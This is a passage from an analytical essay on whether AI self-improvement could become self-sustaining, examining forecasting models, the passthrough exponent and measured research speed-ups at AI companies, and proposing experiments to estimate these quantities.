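With a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, both averages over three fields of AI research, the exponent is 0.39. The remaining steps are:

1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The growth rate has risen tenfold once A has doubled log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 = 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.
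4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency.
5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 17 months.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Pace at its end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

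Most of the speed-up comes late. The pace is still less than three times its starting level after a year, then roughly quadruples in the next five months. Under the same equation, it becomes infinite after 19 months. In any forecast of this form, the tenfold speed-up comes nine tenths of the way to the date when the pace becomes infinite, which is where the equation is least likely to hold.

### The same forecast with the exponent free

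With the passthrough exponent left free, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c A^(λη−β) = c A^(1.40η − 1.01)

The exponent is zero when η equals β/λ, which is 1.01 ÷ 1.40, or 0.72. Progress speeds up if η is above that value and slows down if it is below.

Write x for λη − β. Solving the equation shows that the time A takes to grow from 1 to any later level is proportional to 1 − A^(−x). For the first doubling this is 1 − 2^(−x). When the growth rate has risen tenfold, A^x is 10, so it is 0.9. With the first doubling at 4.5 months,

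months to a tenfold pace = 4.5 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 2^(−x))

The table applies this formula. Chan and colleagues published the figures in the row for an η of 1. The other figures are new calculations, and they don't account for limits on compute and data.

| η | λη − β | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Software gain after one year | Months to a tenfold pace | Software gain needed for a tenfold pace |
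|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.31 | −19% | 4.9-fold | never | – |
| 0.7 | −0.03 | −2% | 6.2-fold | never | – |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | +8% | 7.2-fold | 55 | 1.2 billion-fold |
| 1 | 0.39 | +31% | 13-fold | 17 | 370-fold |
| 1.1 | 0.53 | +44% | 25-fold | 13 | 77-fold |
| 2 | 1.79 | +246% | infinite after 6 months | 6 | 3.6-fold |

All the inputs are for training efficiency, so η must be the exponent for training efficiency too. Under the Chinchilla rule, η is 0.5 for a company that uses better training methods only to make its models smaller. Davidson and Houlden estimate that η is 2 for a company that uses them to build better AI researchers. Both values are defensible given the evidence, but the forecast shows a gradual slowdown with an η of 0.5 and an explosion within months with an η of 2.

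Small errors in η also matter. The pace rises tenfold in 25 months if η is 0.9 and in 13 months if it is 1.1. Greenblatt's estimate, which is about 1.6 when converted into copies, gives 7 months. The row for 0.8 technically describes an explosion, but software would have to improve a billion-fold before the pace rose tenfold, and software may reach its limits first.

Over a single year, the lower rows of the table differ far more than the upper ones. At today's pace, software would improve 6.3-fold in a year. An η of 0.5 reduces that only to 4.9-fold, because the slowdown builds up over several doublings. The results differ much more after 17 months, when software would have improved about 8-fold with an η of 0.5 and about 320-fold with an η of 1.

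The speed-ups also depend on the unusually high λ of 1.40. If λ is 1 and the returns to research are the same, the threshold stays at 0.72, but reaching a tenfold pace takes 23 months when η is 1, 18 months when it is 1.1 and 7 months when it is 2. All of these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months instead of every 4.5, the published time of 17 months becomes 32 months.

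If the model includes experimental compute again, with labour supplying 60% of research input and compute the rest, as in Greenblatt's estimate, the effective λ is 0.84. The threshold then rises to 1.20, so an η of 1 gives a slowdown. Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress past 2028. AI systems can now generate much of their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how far that will extend to other fields.

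### A simulation with an initial jump and a ceiling

Forethought's Davidson and Houlden add a sudden jump in pace when AI takes over the research and a limit to how good software can get, both of which the forecast above lacks. Their simulation begins when 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. The stock of chips stays fixed, and η is 1 by definition. Each run draws four inputs at random.

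| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r, at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 |
| Doublings of the pace per doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

At least three years of AI progress happen within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years of progress do in 18%. Within four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. A year of AI progress here means the amount that software and hardware together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that amount to software, so three years of AI progress require six years' worth of software progress.

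The initial jump has the largest influence on the one-year results. If the pace never changed after the jump, fitting six years of software progress into one year would require a jump of at least 6, which 60% of draws have. Twenty years' worth, enough for ten years of AI progress, would require a jump of at least 20, which 17% of draws have. These shares are almost the same as the published 57% and 18%, although the calculation leaves out the limits of software. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and those that slow down roughly cancel out. The four-month results depend much more on acceleration, since a constant pace would give only 21% and zero.

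The size of the jump is mostly a matter of judgement and does not depend on η. Five AI researchers who were asked directly gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times as fast. When they estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs, their answers implied progress 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

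The exponent enters this simulation through the units, because Davidson and Houlden convert training gains into copies. Without that conversion, the median r would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and software's recent doubling time would be 6 months instead of 3. Running their procedure with every other input at its median gives about 4.4 years of AI progress in the first year with the conversion, and about 2 years without it. Even with the conversion, the pace never rises much more than 30% above its level just after the jump, because r falls as software improves and drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit.

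Davidson and Houlden also run a version of the simulation that begins before full automation. AI speeds up research gradually in this version, so they start it with a median r of 1.7 and put the limit three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years in one rises from 17% to 32%. High returns and distant limits therefore matter mainly for the most extreme outcomes. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

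### Feedback between research sectors

A software sector that could not sustain explosive growth alone might do so with help from other sectors. Davidson and colleagues model a network of sectors in which growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Their simulation reaches infinite growth within six years even though AI does only 5% of the work outside software.

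A small contribution from other sectors can make progress accelerate when it would otherwise slow down. Suppose that a one percent improvement in software leads, after diminishing returns, to a further 0.8% improvement in software and 0.3% in hardware, and that a one percent improvement in hardware leads to 0.8% in hardware and 0.3% in software. Progress in either sector alone would slow down, since 0.8 is below 1. With both sectors, each one percent improvement leads to further improvements totalling 1.1%, so progress accelerates.

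The exponent still matters in a network. If η for software were half as large, and all of software's effects came through research labour, its contributions would fall to 0.4% and 0.15%. The combined strength of the loops (the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects) would fall from 1.1 to 0.89, and there would be no explosion. Davidson and colleagues' result therefore depends on how strongly the sectors boost one another as well as on how much of the work AI does.

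*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that a group of organisations that learn from each other can sustain accelerating progress even if none of them could do so alone. An η estimated inside one company may therefore understate the feedback across the industry.

Some forecasts reach conclusions that barely depend on η. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that AI research labour grows in proportion to effective training compute, which rises tenfold a year, and to the compute for running AI, which rises 2.5-fold. Together these give 25-fold annual growth. An exponent of 0.5 on the training part would lower this to about 8-fold, and an exponent of 2 would raise it to 250-fold. But the main conclusion is only that total research effort will grow far faster than it has with human researchers. According to the paper, this should hold even if AI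 progress slows by a factor of 100.

### Why a constant exponent should not be carried far

The tenfold speed-up in the forecast by Chan and colleagues requires λη − β to stay at 0.39 while software improves 370-fold. They acknowledge that the returns to research must eventually fall below 1, but their calculation doesn't include this decline.

How soon it matters depends on how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Houlden estimate this by comparing AI with people. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a gain of about four factors of ten, give or take two. They add another four to ten factors of ten for ways to do better than the brain, such as much more and better training data, but admit that this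 part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

Their rule for falling returns changes the forecast by Chan and colleagues. If r starts at 1.39 and falls steadily to zero over 11 factors of ten, the pace peaks at about 4.6 times its starting level, just under two years in, and then declines. The peak is 2.3 times with 6 factors of ten and 9.2 times with 16, so the pace never rises tenfold in this range. The rule is a guess, since returns could worsen much sooner or hold up until software is close to its limits. But the published figure of 17 months depends on returns staying constant.

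The passthrough exponent may also change as software improves. Suppose η starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling of A, perhaps because extra copies become less useful. It drops below 0.72 after about six doublings, when the pace has only doubled. An η that rose with each doubling would have the opposite effect. Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that constant elasticities are an assumption of the model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that even strong self-sustaining acceleration can end when the remaining research problems get harder.

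Ord raises a more basic problem, which is that nothing requires progress to follow a power law at all. Suppose the speed of progress is some function f(A). The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A), so the time to reach infinity is

∫ dA / f(A)

taken from today's level upwards. A reaches infinity at a definite date only if this integral is finite. When f(A) is a power of A, every path that beats exponential growth meets this condition. Other functions can beat exponential growth without meeting it. In the table, t is time and t* is the date of infinity. The row for A^1.39 is the forecast by Chan and colleagues, and the others come from Ord.

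| Speed of progress, f(A) | How A grows | Infinite at a definite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | like t² | no |
| A | exponentially | no |
| A log A | as the exponential of an exponential | no |
| A (log A)² | like the exponential of 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| A^1.39 | like 1/(t* − t)^2.6 | yes |
| A² | like 1/(t* − t) | yes |

The third row could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers this plausible but says that even mild diminishing returns could rule it out. The case that growth stays finite is much stronger if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

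Measurements of AI progress are so rough that early data would hardly distinguish the third row from the fifth. The units can be chosen so that in both, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the growth rate initially rises 0.39% for each one percent increase in A. The next two doublings then take 3.4 and 2.6 months under the power law, and 3.6 and 3.0 months under A log A. But the power law reaches ten times its initial pace after 17 months, when software has improved 370-fold, while A log A takes 43 months, by which time software has improved about ten-billion-fold.

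For this reason, Ord argues that a measured elasticity above 1 is only limited evidence that an explosion is under way, and one below 1 is only limited evidence against it. Rising growth rates aren't enough to produce an explosion either. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising that way, progress would outpace any exponential but never become infinite. Knowing whether the elasticity is rising or falling would help more.

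A forecast of faster-than-exponential progress can also depend on which scale the modeller picked. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, but the same improvement is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. On some scales, an infinite value doesn't imply unlimited ability. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but it may still be unable to do other work.

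### Signs that a forecast misuses the assumption

- The software level has no unit. The write-up makes labour proportional to "software quality" and then takes its growth rate from a study of training efficiency.
- The returns to research and the doubling time are in different units. A typical case combines an r for training efficiency with a doubling time based on falling prices.
- The text goes straight from an r above 1 to an explosion, without a sentence on how better software becomes research labour.
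- A footnote calls the exponent conservative because the company could always run more copies, but the data are about training.
- One effect appears twice. For example, the write-up raises r because future AI researchers will be smarter, and later raises the labour exponent for the same reason.
- The sensitivity tests vary r, the starting pace and the limits of software, but every run uses the same labour equation.
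- The forecast gives a date for a tenfold or infinite pace but doesn't say how much software would have to improve by then.
- The write-up treats a jump in pace after automation as proof of self-sustaining acceleration, although a large one-time increase in labour would produce the same jump with any η.

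## Measuring the response inside AI companies

AI companies can observe how much more research they get done as their models improve, so the link between software and research labour doesn't have to remain an assumption. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three parts that a company could measure:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

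Research effort here is a single total for human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute, and efficiency means training efficiency. Both responses are elasticities.

Multiplying the two responses gives the percentage rise in research effort from one percent more training efficiency. If AI researchers did all the work and needed no other input, this product would be η, and the one-for-one assumption would set it to 1. In a real company, people and experiments also count. Let s be the percentage rise in research effort from one percent more AI labour. The condition is then

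r × s × η > 1

If r and η are both 1 but s is 0.2, the left side is 0.2. So a company could get one percent more AI labour from each one percent gain in efficiency and still be far from self-sustaining acceleration.

### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1 because training efficiency has roughly tripled each year and they assume research effort has too. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one percent more training efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. The remaining response therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive (17% with compounding). For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, a gain of one point, would have to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

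If returns are 1, this threshold is the one-for-one assumption in different units, because research effort that rises 15% per point also rises 1% for each 1% gain in training efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues start their estimate in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, a 1% gain in AI efficiency adds about 0.56% more research labour. A one-for-one response would have required about a 12-fold gain.

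The fourfold figure is probably too high for this purpose. It comes from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and it describes how much people get done, while research effort also includes experiments. If labour supplied a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would raise total research effort by 59%, or about 3% per point.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast training efficiency has grown. The table keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year and applies the range of efficiency growth estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, excluding the one for small models.

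| Growth in training efficiency per year | Returns to research | Research gain needed per point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 20% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1 | 17% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 14% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 8% | 3.2-fold |

In the last row, a fourfold gain would be enough. The 10-fold estimate covers all software improvements combined, which arguably better matches what AI researchers work on. The finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends as much on a growth rate as on AI labour. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration a very loose first draft and consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

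Spending offers another way to estimate the same response. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, s equals the share of its research budget that goes on running AI researchers. The response of research effort to capability is then this share times γ, the value of a better model relative to more copies, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. Even with γ at 0.3, the response reaches the threshold of 0.15 only if running AI researchers takes up at least half of the research budget. An estimate of 9% per point implies a share between 29% and 58%, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on AI researchers compared with staff and experiments. This is another reason to suspect that staff overstate their gains, although companies still adjusting to coding agents may be spending less on them than they are worth.

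### Why the figure is probably rising

A steep recent rise may not show in an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of little use to researchers. Suppose the first 12 points doubled what staff got done and the last four doubled it again. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but it would have been 6% over the first 12 points and 19% over the last four, which is above the threshold.

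The share s should also grow as companies spend more on running AI researchers, which would raise the response even if η stayed the same. Chan and colleagues cite the same calibration when they conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

### What staff reports and code counts measure

Surveys provide the most direct figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much more value they created with AI, and Cunningham and colleagues summarise the answers as gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked about value because speed can overstate the benefit. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display in a fraction of the usual time, but might never have built it without AI. Value is the right quantity for η, but the sample included 129 academics and PhD students, whose work may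 differ from research at a leading AI company.

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the staff survey in that report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and because people find such gains hard to judge.

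Even a perfectly accurate survey of this kind would not give the exponent η. It compares a good model with no AI, while η depends on the difference between one model and a slightly better one.

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every model Kwa tried, a researcher's total output more than doubled, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. In a simple version, researchers spend half their time coding both before and after the change. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about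 2.8.

The value of extra code depends largely on whether it can make up for other work. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half the time, people could never produce more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise then means that coding used to take most of the time, code is replacing other work, or much of the new code is worth little. Another reader reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

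By Anthropic's count, AI did 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% in August. This share is closer to a measure of automation. If all of that work would have been done anyway, and people moved to the remaining tasks, output would have risen by about a third (0.99 ÷ 0.74). But Anthropic says its staff also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises the share without freeing anyone's time.

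OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding agents measures an input, not the research gained from it. A rise from 0.01% to 1% and a rise from 0.5% to 50% are both 100-fold, but only the second would redirect a large part of the company's research compute. Growth this fast could still lower the returns to research. If the agents made up 5% of research spending and their compute kept growing 100-fold every six months, total research effort would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If efficiency still tripled each year, the returns would drop from 1 to 0.73.

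OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures are a start on estimating the share s, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no data. If a researcher cost the company $4,000 a working day, the median researcher's AI use would add about 15% to that cost. But average use is probably well above the median, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its prices.

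An agent-workday is also not equivalent to a workday of human-quality research. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

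### From faster staff to faster progress

Estimates also differ on how much a gain in labour speeds up progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which would be about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very doubtful and guesses that staff working five times as fast would be enough. It estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies a figure of around eight times. If these relations are power laws, staff who work four times as fast make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times on Redwood's.

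METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the pace of model improvement directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

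On these figures, AI has made capabilities improve about 1.7 times as fast as they would have without it. Under Anthropic's 40-fold rule, that speedup would require its staff to work about 18 times as fast as without AI, which nobody claims. Under Redwood's guess, it would require them to work about 3.5 times as fast. This suggests that Anthropic's rule was too pessimistic, unless METR's measurement or its guess of 80% is badly off.

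Algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the index did, because capability also grows with training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Suppose that training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and that training efficiency had been tripling. For AI to make capabilities improve 1.7 times as fast, it would have to make efficiency grow about 2.7 times as fast. If research effort rose by the same factor, the increase would be 6% per point over 16 points. But most of the acceleration is recent, and over eight points the increase would be 13% per point, close to the threshold.

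A jump in pace can also have other causes. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index nearly doubled in April 2024. This was before coding agents were in wide use, and at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. A large one-time gain in labour raises the pace whatever the exponent is, so the new measurements show that AI labour matters, but not how much the next improvement will add.

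### Tests of research ability

Tests on fixed tasks avoid relying on people's impressions. In one that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. Humans still chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The test also covered only one generation of models, so it can't show how much performance changes from one generation to the next.

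The exponent would be the growth rate of test performance divided by the growth rate of effective compute over the same period. Suppose the compute that models need for experiments to reach a given result halved every three months, a 16-fold gain a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold and training efficiency threefold, effective compute grew 13.5-fold, and the exponent would be about 1.1. If capabilities were instead improving 1.9 times as fast as those rates imply, it would be about 0.6. Even then, the result would reflect research taste, the exponent τ in the earlier discussion, more than the amount of research labour.

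The tests that companies publish alongside new models are hard to use in this way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complex debugging. These results have no common scale, so they don't show how many more copies of a model, or how much better a model, it would take to solve the debugging problems.

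Anthropic tests successive models on the same task, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview, less than a year later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But the score depends on how much waste the original code contains, so the rise from 3 to 52 doesn't mean that the newer model does the work of 17 copies of the older one. In another test, models suggested a next step for research sessions that had gone off course. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model from November 2025. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

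These tests also become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. A test that the newest models nearly always pass would make further software gains look worthless.

### Data that would narrow the range

Spending records would be the easiest to collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much of their research budgets they spend on people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each part grows. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. The figures would give s and improve estimates of the returns to research, but η couldn't be worked out from them, because a company can spend heavily on running AI researchers whether or not better software makes them much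 more productive.

Companies could also record running efficiency at fixed ability, which is how much computing power each new system needs to complete the same research tasks equally well on the same chips. This would give an estimate of r in the units that determine the number of copies, and show whether gains on public benchmarks carry over to research. If the computing power needed for a benchmark halves but the computing power needed for research tasks falls by only 30%, the company can run 43% more AI researchers, and η for the benchmark measure is 0.51. If both halve, η is 1, and if the computing power needed for research tasks falls by a larger percentage than that needed for the benchmark, η is above 1.

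To measure how labour and experimental compute combine, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Varying the number of people would be expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest version is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Answers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.8 times would fit the Cobb-Douglas function, because 1.4 multiplied by 1.3 is about 1.8. If the third answer were well above 1.8, it would mean that labour and compute are poor substitutes, so extra AI researchers would achieve less and less without more chips.

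None of these measures how much better a researcher a training gain buys. For that, a company would have to give the same research tasks to more copies of an old model and to a better one. It could train two models with the same amount of computing power, one with last year's methods and one with this year's, and record how far training efficiency had improved in between. Teams of each would then work on identical problems with the same experimental compute and the same deadline. The newer model would get a fixed amount of running compute, and the company would add copies of the older one until the results matched. If training efficiency rose by a factor of g and the older model needs m times as much running compute, then

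η = ln m ÷ ln g

For a threefold gain in training efficiency, the possible results are:

| Running compute the older model needs to match the newer one | η |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times as much | 0.5 |
| 3 times as much | 1 |
| 9 times as much | 2 |
| No amount is enough | no single value |

The last result would support Tadepalli's objection that extra copies can't replace a better researcher. The experiment would also give λ, because it would measure how much each doubling of the older model's team adds.

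The models have to differ enough in capability for the result to be distinguishable from noise. If η is 1 and the models are one point apart on the capabilities index, the older one needs only 17% more copies, which would be hard to detect on open-ended research. At five points apart, it needs about 2.2 times as many. The tasks also have to be new to both models, so that the comparison doesn't measure memory, and too hard for either to finish, so that neither reaches the maximum score. Repeating the experiment with each new generation, and at more than one scale of training, would show whether η is rising or falling.
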